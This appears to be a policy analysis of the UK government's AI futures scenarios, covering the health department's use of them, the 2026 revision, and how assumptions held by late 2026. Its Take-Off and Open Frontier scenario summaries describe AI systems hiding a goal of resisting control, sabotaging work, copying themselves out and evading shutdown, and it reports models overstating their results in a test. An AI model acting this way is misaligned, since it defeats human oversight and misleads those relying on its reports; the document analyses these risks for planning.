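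The argument for collaboration is that AI problems are harder to manage if only some countries act. Open source models, for example, cross borders freely. GO-Science also argued that governments should set up cooperation before AI has large economic effects, because countries will find it harder to agree once they are competing for the gains.

A "low regret" action still costs money. It might help in all five scenarios but be a poor use of money if something else would help more. GO-Science did not estimate what any of these actions would cost or achieve, so a department could not use the list to set a budget.

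GO-Science left three larger questions open: how freely developers should share powerful models, how fast AI should progress, and how to divide the gains. It expected the last to be "hotly debated" until 2030, because every scenario carries a risk that some people or industries get left behind. Departments can use a stress test to see what follows from each answer, but not to choose between them. In the worked example, a duty on people who modify models would make the technology less open, and whether the duty is worth that loss is a political decision.

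### What the health department did

The fullest published account of a department using the scenarios is a case study from the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) in GO-Science's 2026 report. DHSC wanted to test its current strategies, find out where they might fail, and identify actions that would work in several futures. It adapted the new scenarios instead of writing its own. It must have worked from a draft, since the case study and the finished scenarios came out in the same document.

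DHSC began with the six critical uncertainties of the 2026 set and made one large change. It took high AI capability as given, on the grounds that the strategic question for health and care was how the UK would use, govern and profit from advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. It then gave four of the other uncertainties a meaning specific to health and care:

- Access became the question of whether the system has the infrastructure and skills to use AI on a large scale, and whom it would depend on as a result.
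- Security became the question of whether rules can manage the risks without making the UK less competitive.
- Adoption covered how deeply AI becomes part of the system, and whether the UK builds up abilities of its own or gets locked in to one supplier's platform.
- Global cooperation covered whether the UK builds or buys its AI, and how much influence it has over international standards.

The sixth uncertainty, labour displacement, is missing from the list, although DHSC did look at the workforce later in the exercise.

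Next, DHSC chose three of the five scenarios. In Augmented Growth, AI mostly helps people do their jobs and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, it replaces many office workers and most of the profits go abroad. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost everything, and the leading system secretly works against human control. DHSC extended all three further into the future to create more extreme conditions.

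It examined each scenario from the same two sets of angles, which made it possible to compare them properly. The first set was strategic and covered how ready the UK is, who captures the value, and how well the country competes. The second covered the effects on the health system, the care system, patients' experience, the workforce and equity.

Finally, DHSC interviewed people in health, social care and the AI industry, including clinicians, regulators and academics, as well as officials from DHSC and other parts of government. It asked them whether the scenarios were credible and complete, and what opportunities and threats each might bring. Researchers anonymised the transcripts, sorted the answers by theme and used them to improve the scenarios.

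This was more thorough than filling in a grid, and the interviews gave people with practical knowledge a chance to object. The case study describes the method, but GO-Science did not report how many people DHSC interviewed, which strategies it tested, what it found or whether it changed any policy. The only result in the account is a better set of scenarios.

### What DHSC lost by leaving out slow progress

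DHSC left out the two scenarios in which progress slows. In Slow Burn, AI causes less disruption than people expected, and in Open Frontier, freely available models nearly match the best private ones. There was a case for leaving them out, since AI had improved very quickly by 2026 and three scenarios allow a more detailed analysis than five. A health service that is ready for very capable AI might also seem ready for less capable AI.

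A hospital trust that expects AI to take over much of its paperwork may hire fewer administrators. In the Slow Burn scenario, the technology still needs regular human help, and public opposition discourages some organisations from using it in healthcare. The trust would then be short of staff, and testing its plan only against rapid progress would not have revealed that risk.

The choice also removed much of the uncertainty over adoption that DHSC had meant to study. GO-Science scores adoption from 1 to 5, and the three scenarios DHSC kept all score 4 or 5. Slow Burn and Open Frontier, which it dropped, score 1 and 3. DHSC may have considered slower adoption when it rewrote the scenarios for health, but the case study does not mention it.

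GO-Science acknowledges that legal, organisational or cultural barriers might leave very capable AI largely unused, but says its scenarios generally assume otherwise. This could easily happen in a health service, where a mistake can kill someone and staff often work with old computer systems, so it would have been a useful fourth scenario for DHSC.

DHSC may have lost more by leaving out Open Frontier. It wanted to know whether the UK would build or buy its AI and how far it would depend on particular suppliers. In Open Frontier, organisations can adapt good models cheaply, and countries such as the UK depend less on the United States. The same models help criminals and hostile states launch cyber-attacks, which is a concern for hospitals. Frontier AI is not as widely available in any of the three scenarios DHSC kept.

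The AI in both slow futures is also far more advanced than DHSC's reasoning implies. Even at the lowest capability score in the 2026 set, systems are substantially better than those of 2026. DHSC could therefore have accepted that advanced AI was coming and still kept all five scenarios.

### Evidence of wider use

GO-Science says departments have used the 2023 scenarios "widely across government" and that the scenarios are "in regular demand". In her foreword, McLean adds that officials have used them to stress-test policies and explore the effects of AI. Neither she nor GO-Science names a policy tested against them or says how many departments or workshops used them.

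GO-Science would know who had asked for its help, so there is no particular reason to doubt the claim. But it comes from the office that wrote the scenarios, and "use" could mean anything from a full stress test to a mention in a presentation. The DHSC case doesn't directly support the claim, because DHSC used the 2026 set. Thirteen government bodies took part in the workshops for that set, but this doesn't show that they tested policies against the scenarios.

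Outside government, Bourne and Ismail's *Policymaking for Frontier AI in 2030*, on the law firm Burges Salmon's website, summarises the 2023 scenarios and recommends scenario planning as a way to identify risks and plan strategy. It gives no example of a client who has used the method.

Even a long list of users would not show that the exercises lead to better decisions. GO-Science calls scenarios "a well-established and valuable tool for strategic planning", but does not compare policies developed with and without them. Such a comparison would be difficult, because nobody can tell how well a policy for 2030 works until 2030. A department could easily run a more modest check by writing down its plan and main assumptions before a workshop, recording what it changed afterwards, and reviewing two years later whether the changes had helped. Officials could at least learn whether the exercise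 had changed anyone's mind.

### Setting priorities without probabilities

A common objection to scenarios like these applies to the worked example. A department can't prepare equally for everything, so it needs some idea of what is likely in order to set priorities. GO-Science gave no probabilities in 2023, and in 2026 it said they were "outside the scope" of its report.

One good argument against giving a whole scenario a probability is that the figure would mean very little. The Unpredictable Advanced AI scenario requires, among other things, a chip shortage, a breakthrough by open source developers and big laboratories that fail to anticipate it. If a scenario depends on five independent events, each with an even chance, the chance of all five is about 3%. The danger it illustrates could arise in many other ways, so the low figure would mislead officials. The scenarios also overlap, so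 their probabilities would not add up to 100%.

Officials can also work out whether a precaution is worth its cost without a forecast. Suppose a backup system for hospitals would cost £20 million and would prevent £400 million of damage if a certain kind of attack happened. The system is worth buying if the chance of the attack is more than 20 ÷ 400, or 5%. They only have to decide whether the chance is above or below 5%, which is often much easier than estimating it exactly.

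But these replies don't remove the need for judgements about likelihood, which recur throughout the exercises. Officials who test a plan against a shock have to ask whether it makes each scenario more or less likely. In its 2026 findings, GO-Science expects a few companies to continue dominating the frontier, which suggests that it considers Open Frontier less likely than some of the other scenarios. It says the findings are not predictions, but a busy official would very likely read this one as a prediction.

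DHSC also made a judgement of this kind when it assumed high capability. Another department might assume slow progress and plan for something quite different. McLean wants the scenarios to be a "shared baseline" for thinking about AI across government, which will be hard to achieve if each department uses its own unstated probabilities.

The objection is therefore partly right. GO-Science had good reason not to give each scenario a probability, but it could publish forecasts of specific events alongside the scenarios. For example, it could ask experts how likely the best open model is to be less than six months behind the best closed one at the end of 2028. Officials could use the forecast to help decide how much to spend on preparing for the Open Frontier scenario, and later compare it with what happened.

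### Stories in which the government does nothing

The other main objection is to the policy-off rule, whose premise GO-Science itself called implausible. In the Unpredictable Advanced AI scenario, attacks on public services become more frequent and more severe. Any real government would respond before the end of the decade, though perhaps badly.

This can distort a stress test. A new rule will look better than it should if officials compare it with a world in which nobody acts, because an emergency law might have prevented some of the same harm. Officials also can't see the damage that a panicked response could do. After a serious attack, for example, ministers might ban all open models, which would stop academics from using them to develop vaccines.

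The defence of leaving new policy out of the scenarios is that a test needs a neutral starting point. If GO-Science had included a licensing scheme, a department with a different scheme in mind could not have tested it fairly. GO-Science would also have had to guess what future ministers would do, and the UK had a new government within a year of the first scenarios.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, takes the opposite approach in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* and recommends writing a plausible story in which a proposal makes the world better. It argues that many proposals for dealing with AGI "fall apart under scenario scrutiny", because the writer runs into difficulties that an abstract argument had hidden.

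For example, a story in which the developer-only rule prevented the disaster in Unpredictable Advanced AI would require each component to look dangerous enough by itself for its developer to hold it back, and every other group to be unable to build a substitute. Both are hard to believe, so the rule's weakness becomes clear within a few sentences.

AI Futures Project is arguing for its own method, and a determined writer can make almost any policy succeed in a story. A sceptical colleague should therefore read the story, or write another version in which the policy fails.

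A team can also combine the two approaches. GO-Science's grid already includes a question about what a "success narrative" for the policy might look like. The team could first use the policy-off scenarios to test every proposal under the same conditions, then repeat the test with the responses it expects from ministers, companies and other governments to see whether the policy is still worth having.

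## How the June 2026 revision changed the scenarios

GO-Science calls the 2026 set an update of its 2025 report, but it rewrote all five scenarios and the evidence behind them. Since the original work, chatbots had developed into agents that could carry out long tasks with little help, and ChatGPT's weekly users had grown from about 200 million in mid-2024 to around 800 million by late 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a model for a fraction of what its Western competitors spent, and the US government had shifted its priority from safety to growth.

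### Who made the new set

GO-Science worked with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and with DSIT, which was the technology ministry at the time. Officials from 13 government bodies came to the workshops, including the Treasury, the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence. The Department for Work and Pensions is missing from the list, as it was in 2023. Its omission is harder to understand this time, because unemployment reaches at least recession levels in two of the new scenarios.

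Of the 16 outside experts named in 2026, only Shane Legg of Google DeepMind worked for a leading frontier laboratory. In 2023, six of the 29 came from Google DeepMind alone. Most of the 2026 experts work at universities and think tanks, and they include two economists, Diane Coyle and Anton Korinek. Commercial influence is therefore less of a worry, though GO-Science probably heard from fewer people who had seen models before their release. Like the 2023 list, the 2026 list doesn't distinguish people who reviewed drafts from those who only gave advice.

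### Changes to the uncertainties and the scores

GO-Science kept the five original uncertainties broadly as they were and made labour displacement, which had been part of use, a sixth.

The revision moved constraints (shortages of data, computing power and efficient algorithms) from the access uncertainty to the capability uncertainty. Open models and plentiful chips therefore no longer always go together, which was one of the odder features of the 2023 access axis. The new axis, "distribution and model access", still combines several things: how many companies and countries compete at the frontier, how far open-weight models lag behind private ones, and what people pay.

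The revision renamed the "safety" axis "security" and changed what it covers, although GO-Science presents the new name as one of several clearer titles. Misuse by criminals and hostile states, which came under "use" in 2023, now counts towards security. The axis no longer covers bias, which is also absent from the seven key findings, although in 2023 GO-Science recommended reducing bias whatever the future held. A recruitment system that unfairly rejects older applicants could now get a good security score if it does exactly what its operator wants.

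The scores still run from 1 to 5, but they are relative to the technology of 2026 and to what could plausibly happen by 2030. A capability score of 1 means systems substantially better than those of 2026, and an adoption score of 1 still means widespread use. A security score of 5 allows for some malicious use, because nobody could prevent all of it.

A high score isn't always good, since a 5 on the new labour axis means that AI mainly replaces people. GO-Science seems to have overlooked this in the text that describes its charts for people who can't see them. It says the Transformation Economy scenario has "mixed results, led by Adoption, Security and Displacement", which treats displacement as a good result.

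Six axes with two ends each give 64 combinations, twice as many as in 2023. GO-Science says it used the same method as before, but it describes a shortlist and a vote only for the 2023 scenarios. It may have adapted those scenarios instead of choosing new ones from the 64, since it writes of old scores being "raised" or "lowered" when it compares the two sets.

### Three trajectories for capability

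GO-Science organised the new scenarios around three trajectories. By 2030, progress in AI has slowed, continued at its recent pace or accelerated sharply.

| | Slowdown | Continuation | Take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Overall level | Better than humans at a minority of mental tasks | Matches most humans at most mental tasks | Better than experts at virtually all mental tasks |
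| Length of task, in human working time | Days, in the strongest areas | A month or longer | Any length |
| Human involvement | Help from time to time | High-level direction | Systems act with human-like autonomy |
| AI research | AI speeds it up | AI does much of it, with diminishing returns | AI does it and rapidly improves itself |
| Robots | Repetitive work in controlled places such as factories | Some work in changing conditions, mostly in industry | Complex work in many industries |
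| Scenarios | Slow Burn, Open Frontier | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy | Take-Off |

Even on the slowest trajectory, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cyber security. Both are "verifiable domains", where a computer can check whether an answer is right, so developers can give a model reliable feedback on a huge number of attempts. Such feedback is harder to give on a business strategy or a negotiation, and skilled people remain better at both on this trajectory.

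The main technical question separating the trajectories is whether AI can become as good at tasks that are hard to check as at those that are easy to check. GO-Science gives several ways this could happen before 2030. Models might keep improving as they use more computing power on each answer, researchers might find good feedback signals for open-ended work, or skills learned in mathematics and coding might transfer to other subjects. But the transformer, the design behind current models, might have fundamental limits, and human-level AI could then arrive much later.

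The slow trajectory's advance over 2026 capabilities is less clear than the scoring suggests. GO-Science cites an estimate by the research organisation METR that the best models in February 2026 could complete software tasks that take a person about 12 hours, with a success rate of around 50%. Twelve hours is already more than a working day, so moving to tasks that take "days" is not an enormous step. Most of the improvement would have to be in reliability and in the range of tasks.

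### The scores of the five scenarios

| Axis | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Distribution and model access | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

### Slow Burn

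Progress slows after 2028 because developers run short of computing power and specialised data, and existing designs reach their limits. AI companies' valuations fall in 2028. Many start-ups collapse, and the UK economy suffers for a while but avoids a recession.

Organisations use AI widely but seldom let it work alone. They worry about reliability and legal liability, and populist parties campaign against AI. Agents occasionally and unexpectedly delete their owners' emails. Defences against cyber-attacks generally keep up with the attackers. Hostile states use agents to hold persuasive conversations with voters before elections. Many young people depend on AI companions for friendship, therapy or romance.

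Job losses mostly affect junior staff in areas such as customer service, accountancy and software. Many other office workers keep their jobs but spend the day supervising AI agents. GO-Science assumes that AI spreads about as gradually as electricity did in the early 20th century, and that only a small proportion of firms integrate it successfully by 2030. Productivity improves mainly in the sectors that adopt early, so economic growth rises only modestly.

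Each new scenario has a short outlook to 2040. In the outlook for this one, GO-Science warns that a sudden breakthrough could surprise institutions used to slow progress, and that China could overtake the United States.

### Open Frontier

In this scenario, conflict in East Asia and export controls limit the supply of chips, and progress again slows after 2028. Businesses find that open-weight models are good enough for most purposes and need less computing power than the leading private ones, so they switch. Investors lower their valuations of the leading developers, which sets off a wider fall in the markets. By 2030, American, European and Chinese companies compete near the frontier, and Chinese systems are the usual choice outside the United States and Europe.

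Small firms and criminals can both adapt good models for very little money. AI can run cyber campaigns that last for weeks, and attackers generally stay ahead of defenders. Firms in technology, finance and professional services lay off junior staff and some middle managers. Most of those laid off find other work, often for much lower pay.

GO-Science compares the pace of adoption to that of the internet in the early 21st century, with a sizeable minority of firms using AI in their workflows. It describes the economic gain inconsistently, as a "modest" uplift in the executive summary and as "considerable" extra growth in the economic assumptions. A Treasury official using the scenario to test a spending plan would need to know which description to use.

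Operators also occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources, evade shutdown and increase their own capabilities. This is hard to reconcile with the capability score, because the same systems still need occasional human help and struggle with open-ended tasks. Surviving on the internet while people try to shut them down is a very open-ended task. Expert hacking skills might make up for some of this weakness, but GO-Science does not explain how.

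### Augmented Growth

By 2030, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people stay involved in most tasks because law and custom often require it and there isn't enough computing power to automate everything. Firms mostly use AI to produce more rather than to cut staff. Some people lose routine jobs, but many find work in the AI industry or in supervising AI, and overall unemployment stays stable.

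GO-Science assumes that AI spreads as fast as smartphones did in the 2010s and that around half of businesses have adopted it. Workers become more productive, so their real wages grow at rates last seen in the 2000s. They spend more, which creates work in trades that AI barely affects, such as hospitality and construction. GO-Science thinks the economy could grow by as much as a third over the 2030s, or roughly 2.9% a year.

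Earlier accidents and attacks have led the EU, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and other allies to agree on safety standards. Not every country complies, and compliance is hard to check. Many workers have also lost skills and can't do their jobs properly when the AI fails.

The scenario is hard to reconcile with the policy-off rule. The UK belongs to the Five Eyes, so it would have to help agree the standards. AI also greatly improves public services, which would presumably require ministers to act. GO-Science could defend this by treating such steps as part of the background, but a department testing a policy on AI safety or public services would find that the scenario already assumes some of the action it wants to test.

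### Transformation Economy

From 2029, AI is as capable as in Augmented Growth, but companies use it to replace people. Two American companies have nearly the whole market. An AI system costs much less than an employee doing the same job, and large businesses can run with very few staff. Only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones, often with lower pay and less security. School leavers and graduates suffer especially, because many sectors have almost stopped hiring beginners.

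GO-Science assumes that firms adopt AI at an unprecedented pace and most use it by 2030. Productivity rises dramatically, but growth falls because unemployed people spend less and British firms pay much of what they save to foreign AI and cloud companies. The government collects less income tax and pays more in benefits. There are large protests, and AI becomes the decisive political issue.

In this scenario, AI that can do most remote work arrives in 2029 and pushes unemployment to recession levels by 2030. For that to happen, many companies would have to reorganise within about a year of getting the technology. By GO-Science's own figures, only about a quarter of British firms used AI in 2026, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees used it.

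The scenario also requires a large change in the market. It has open-weight models about 18 months behind the best private ones, but GO-Science puts the gap at around three months in its evidence chapter. If good free models were that close behind, two companies would find it much harder to keep their customers.

### Take-Off

In the most extreme scenario, AI takes over AI research and improves itself rapidly. From 2029, it outperforms experts at almost every mental task, and science makes decades of progress within a few years. The US government and the leading American companies control the best systems through a partnership. Five Eyes allies get limited access several months later, and the public waits longer. China has nationalised its AI industry and is close behind, so both sides neglect safety.

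The leading system acquired a goal of resisting human control during training, without its developers noticing. It hides this goal and secretly sabotages work that might limit its autonomy. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but officials dismiss the concerns because they fear losing the race. By 2030, the system controls critical systems.

GO-Science assumes that most businesses adopt AI at unprecedented speed. Growth matches the post-war boom, although unemployment is above recession levels. Wealthy people's spending and a surge of investment replace the demand that comes from wages in Augmented Growth. Prices rise for manual work and in-person services. In the outlook to 2040, the AI might attack infrastructure or manipulate powerful people to keep its position, and in the worst case it could threaten humanity's survival.

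### How the old scenarios became the new ones

GO-Science matched each new scenario to the most similar old one. The table shows the score from the 2023 set first, then the score from the new narratives. Labour displacement has no 2023 score.

| Old scenario | New scenario | Capability | Access | Safety / security | Use / adoption | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 3 |
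| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | 3 → 1 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | 4 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 3 → 5 | 1 → 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Take-Off | 5 → 5 | 1 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 2 → 1 |

These comparisons need care because the scales changed. Capability falls from 3 in AI "Wild West" to 1 in Open Frontier, and GO-Science explains that the new scenario represents a slowdown. But the AI in Open Frontier is still much more capable than the text generators and voice-copying tools in the old scenario. Its score is lower because expectations of AI rose faster than the capability described in the scenarios.

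The most striking change is in safety, where Advanced AI on a Knife Edge scored 4 and Take-Off scores 1. GO-Science says the lower score reflects the scenario's themes more accurately and brings in the dangers of Unpredictable Advanced AI, which also scored 1. But Take-Off and Advanced AI on a Knife Edge would look rather similar to an official living in them, because in both the leading system appears to work well and people can't be sure it is safe. GO-Science tells readers that the system in Take-Off is deceiving everyone, but leaves open whether the one in Advanced AI on a Knife Edge is safe.

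This makes Take-Off a clearer warning but also changes how officials should use it. They can't use the score of 1 as a warning sign, since the visible incidents seem isolated and each repair seems to work. A team could first read the scenario without the hidden facts, decide what it would do, and then learn what the system was really doing.

In AI Disrupts the Workforce, GO-Science mainly changed how widely people use AI. It raised the score from 3 to 5 because many firms would have to adopt AI before it could cause widespread job losses. The new version also depends less on robots, whose rapid progress was one of the weaker parts of the original. In it, office workers face most of the pressure, though robots and self-driving vehicles are starting to displace people in sectors such as manufacturing.

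GO-Science gives Slow Burn an access score of 3 in the narrative, but writes in the annex comparing the old and new sets that access rose "from 1 to 2". The annex also doesn't mention that Transformation Economy scores lower than its predecessor for capability and safety, or that Take-Off scores higher for access and lower for adoption. GO-Science gives three different dates for the old report, two in the annex and a third, April 2024, on the contents page of the PDF version.

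### What the new set gained and lost

Augmented Growth is a new scenario. It replaced Unpredictable Advanced AI, which GO-Science merged into Take-Off because the two overlapped. Both include dangerous, goal-driven agents. But in Unpredictable Advanced AI, open source developers made the agents and anyone could download them, while in Take-Off a government partnership guards the best systems and notable developers have stopped releasing open-weight models.

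As a result, no new scenario combines the most capable AI with open access. The only one with very open access is Open Frontier, where capability scores 1. GO-Science reasonably argues that openness fits with slow progress because, if open models are six months behind, the delay matters less when little changes in that time. But it also notes that the gap had narrowed during a period of rapid progress. A department worried about terrorists downloading a model as capable as the one in Take-Off will need to write its own scenario.

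The new set fixes two problems with the old one. Take-Off combines tight control with the lowest possible score for security, so readers can no longer infer from the scores that control makes AI safe. Augmented Growth gives officials a scenario with close cooperation, which the 2023 set lacked, and shows that agreed standards can still fail if nobody can check who follows them.

### The same technology in different societies

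Slow Burn and Open Frontier have almost identical AI, as do Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. GO-Science even repeats whole sentences about capability within each pair. The pairing is useful because it shows that technical progress alone doesn't determine what happens to people. A minister who knew for certain that AI would be able to do most remote work in 2030 still couldn't tell whether to expect rising wages or mass unemployment.

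The second pair depends partly on how much more people buy when AI lowers prices. Suppose AI halves the time a lawyer needs to draft a contract. If lower prices lead clients to order three times as many contracts, lawyers have more work than before. If clients order only 50% more, lawyers have a quarter less work. People who lose work also spend less, which can put others out of a job. GO-Science thinks the result depends on how large the productivity gains are, who receives them and what the government does.

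Adoption differs by only one point between Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, but labour displacement differs by two. The number of firms that use AI therefore matters less to displacement than whether they use it to help staff or replace them. GO-Science expected more secure AI to displace more workers, because organisations would trust it to work alone. Augmented Growth is an exception, since it has the highest security score but the second-lowest displacement. Law, custom and scarce computing power limit displacement in that scenario, though GO-Science warns that these limits may not last through the 2030s.

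The pairs don't show which difference matters most, because all the other scores change at once. In Transformation Economy, the market is more concentrated, security is slightly worse and countries cooperate much less. An official therefore couldn't use the comparison to judge whether breaking up the two dominant companies would save any jobs. A team could learn more by changing one thing at a time, such as giving British firms cheap open-weight models and leaving the rest of Transformation Economy as it is. Less money would then go abroad, but employers would have even more reason to automate.

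Take-Off is the only scenario with extremely capable AI, and in it the AI secretly works against people, so officials can't use the set to consider one without the other. Equally capable but trustworthy AI could still cause mass unemployment and give enormous power to whoever controlled it. Governments would need different policies for that world, and research on detecting deceptive AI would do little to help.

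### Limits and outside reactions

GO-Science acknowledges that it built the scenarios around technology and politics, so loneliness, education and inequality appear in the stories but have no axes of their own. It suggests that departments look more closely at job quality and how long people stay in their jobs. It also accepts that shortages of energy and computing power could limit AI in many futures, including some where it assumes rapid adoption.

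The scenarios with high adoption and job losses depend on further assumptions. Investment in computing must keep growing exponentially, training must keep getting more efficient, and AI must become much cheaper than human labour. The UK must also keep its access to foreign models, and neither a public backlash nor large-scale redistribution of income can interfere. GO-Science calls these assumptions "highly uncertain". The last assumption is a strong one, because both Transformation Economy and Take-Off include mass protests.

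GO-Science gives almost no economic figures, and words such as "modest" and "considerable" are hard to test. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper published through Anthropic, is more specific. In its scenario of extreme change, GDP is 32% higher by 2030. That is far beyond the mainstream estimates it cites, which are around 1.5 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year. The 32% figure may well be wrong, but a finance ministry can put it into a budget model to estimate the effect on tax revenue.

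GO-Science left further work on productivity and growth to DSIT's Future of Work Unit and to a planned AI Economics Institute. A month later, the government announced it was abolishing DSIT. Saran (2026), in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, reported that an urgent question about the closure had put ministers under pressure to clarify their funding and strategy for AI and science.

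The new scenarios seem to have drawn little outside criticism. A July 2026 article by Global Government Forum summarises them without assessing whether they are plausible. It also wrongly describes each axis as running from the least to the most unpredictable outcome.

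## Which assumptions have held and which have dated

As of December 2026, the first set of scenarios is three years old and the second is almost six months old. Nobody can yet say which of the ten futures 2030 will resemble, but many of the assumptions both sets make about technology, companies and governments can already be checked against events.

### Capability

In 2023, GO-Science thought the best AI of 2030 might still be limited to "call and response", answering one request at a time. AI had passed that limit by 2025. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of its testing, the best models of late 2023 almost never finished a software task that would take a person an hour. By mid-2025, the best models finished such tasks without help more than 40% of the time.

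METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. In June 2026 GO-Science wrote that the time horizon was doubling about every seven months. Five months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

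The seven-month doubling time was out of date when GO-Science published it. In the same report, GO-Science gives the horizon as 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold rise in 23 months, or a doubling roughly every three months.

These measurements are rough, partly because nobody knows exactly how long a person would need for the hardest tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for this. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is only about four months of progress at the current pace. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time.

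These results make the slow trajectory in the 2026 set harder to defend. In that trajectory, AI can do tasks that take days by 2030, but 27 hours is already more than three working days. Even if the doubling time went back to seven months, the horizon would reach about 320 hours, or two working months, by the end of 2028. If METR's current rate continued, the horizon would pass one working month in the second half of 2027, well before GO-Science's middle trajectory requires it.

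Trends like this can stop, and even specialists find them hard to forecast over short periods. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her software forecasts much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, although the comparison is loose because METR had changed the tasks by then.

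Mathematics is the clearest case of AI overtaking the 2026 scenarios. GO-Science defined its lowest capability score for 2030 as AI that supports discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. The next day the Lean community, which works with a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Earlier that month, a system built by the start-up Physical Superintelligence had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing, on the third day of a run. The Quantum Insider reported this in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026).

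People still contributed, with Alpöge guiding Claude's approach until late in the work. But a slow-progress scenario in which AI struggles to produce new insights in 2030 no longer makes sense for mathematics, because AI produced them in 2026.

### Work that is harder to check

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found that progress had accelerated on three measures. These mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and the group warned that progress might not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

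In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI also tested models on tasks from its own work and marked the results by hand. None of the six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

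METR saw a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so this gap may not last until 2030.

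For now, then, the slow trajectory is too low for mathematics and software but still describes open-ended work fairly well.

The evidence on self-improvement, which marked the high end of the 2023 capability scale, is also mixed. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but already knew of the method.

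But AI can speed researchers up without replacing them. METR studied this at Anthropic and found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there, Newsroom America reported. That would fit the slow trajectory, on which AI accelerates AI research without fully automating it. Outsiders can't judge the estimate properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations.

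Robots have improved less, and in 2026 GO-Science still listed hardware and training data as obstacles. Google DeepMind, in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), reported that a humanoid robot had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept in a factory, the setting where robots are expected to be useful in the slow trajectory. The robot taxis and widespread automation in the AI Disrupts the Workforce scenario would require much more progress.

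### Open models, data and chips

GO-Science assumed in 2023 that a few companies would stay at or near the frontier, and they have. It named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as the leaders. Those three companies made the three highest-ranked models in November 2026, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

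GO-Science was less successful in predicting who would challenge the leading AI companies. The strongest open models came from well-funded Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, rather than from volunteers or small firms. In 2026, GO-Science described these Chinese companies as "effectively public-private partnerships". It may have been right that small developers could not afford to keep up, but open models did not fall far behind.

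Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated that the best open-weight model in December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. The gap also depends on the ability being tested. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cyber security, a figure more relevant to a hospital worried about hackers than a general ranking is.

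If the length of task that AI models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a model three months behind the leader can complete tasks a little more than half as long. That lag is a real disadvantage for a company competing at the frontier, but it hardly protects the public, because criminals can still download a model with the same abilities only a few months after the leader has them.

A government should find it easier to deal with a few rich companies than with many small developers, but most of the important companies are outside the UK.

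The prediction about data has dated badly. In 2023 GO-Science cited estimates that high-quality text could run out as early as 2026, but progress sped up that year. In 2026 GO-Science said that public human-written text may run out before 2030. It also noted that training models to reason uses less human-written data, and that synthetic data and automatically marked exercises might supply much of the rest.

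GO-Science was right that data could become expensive for legal reasons. It warned that copyright cases might leave the best sources affordable only to big companies. Anthropic has since agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a piracy lawsuit, which is more than most start-ups could pay.

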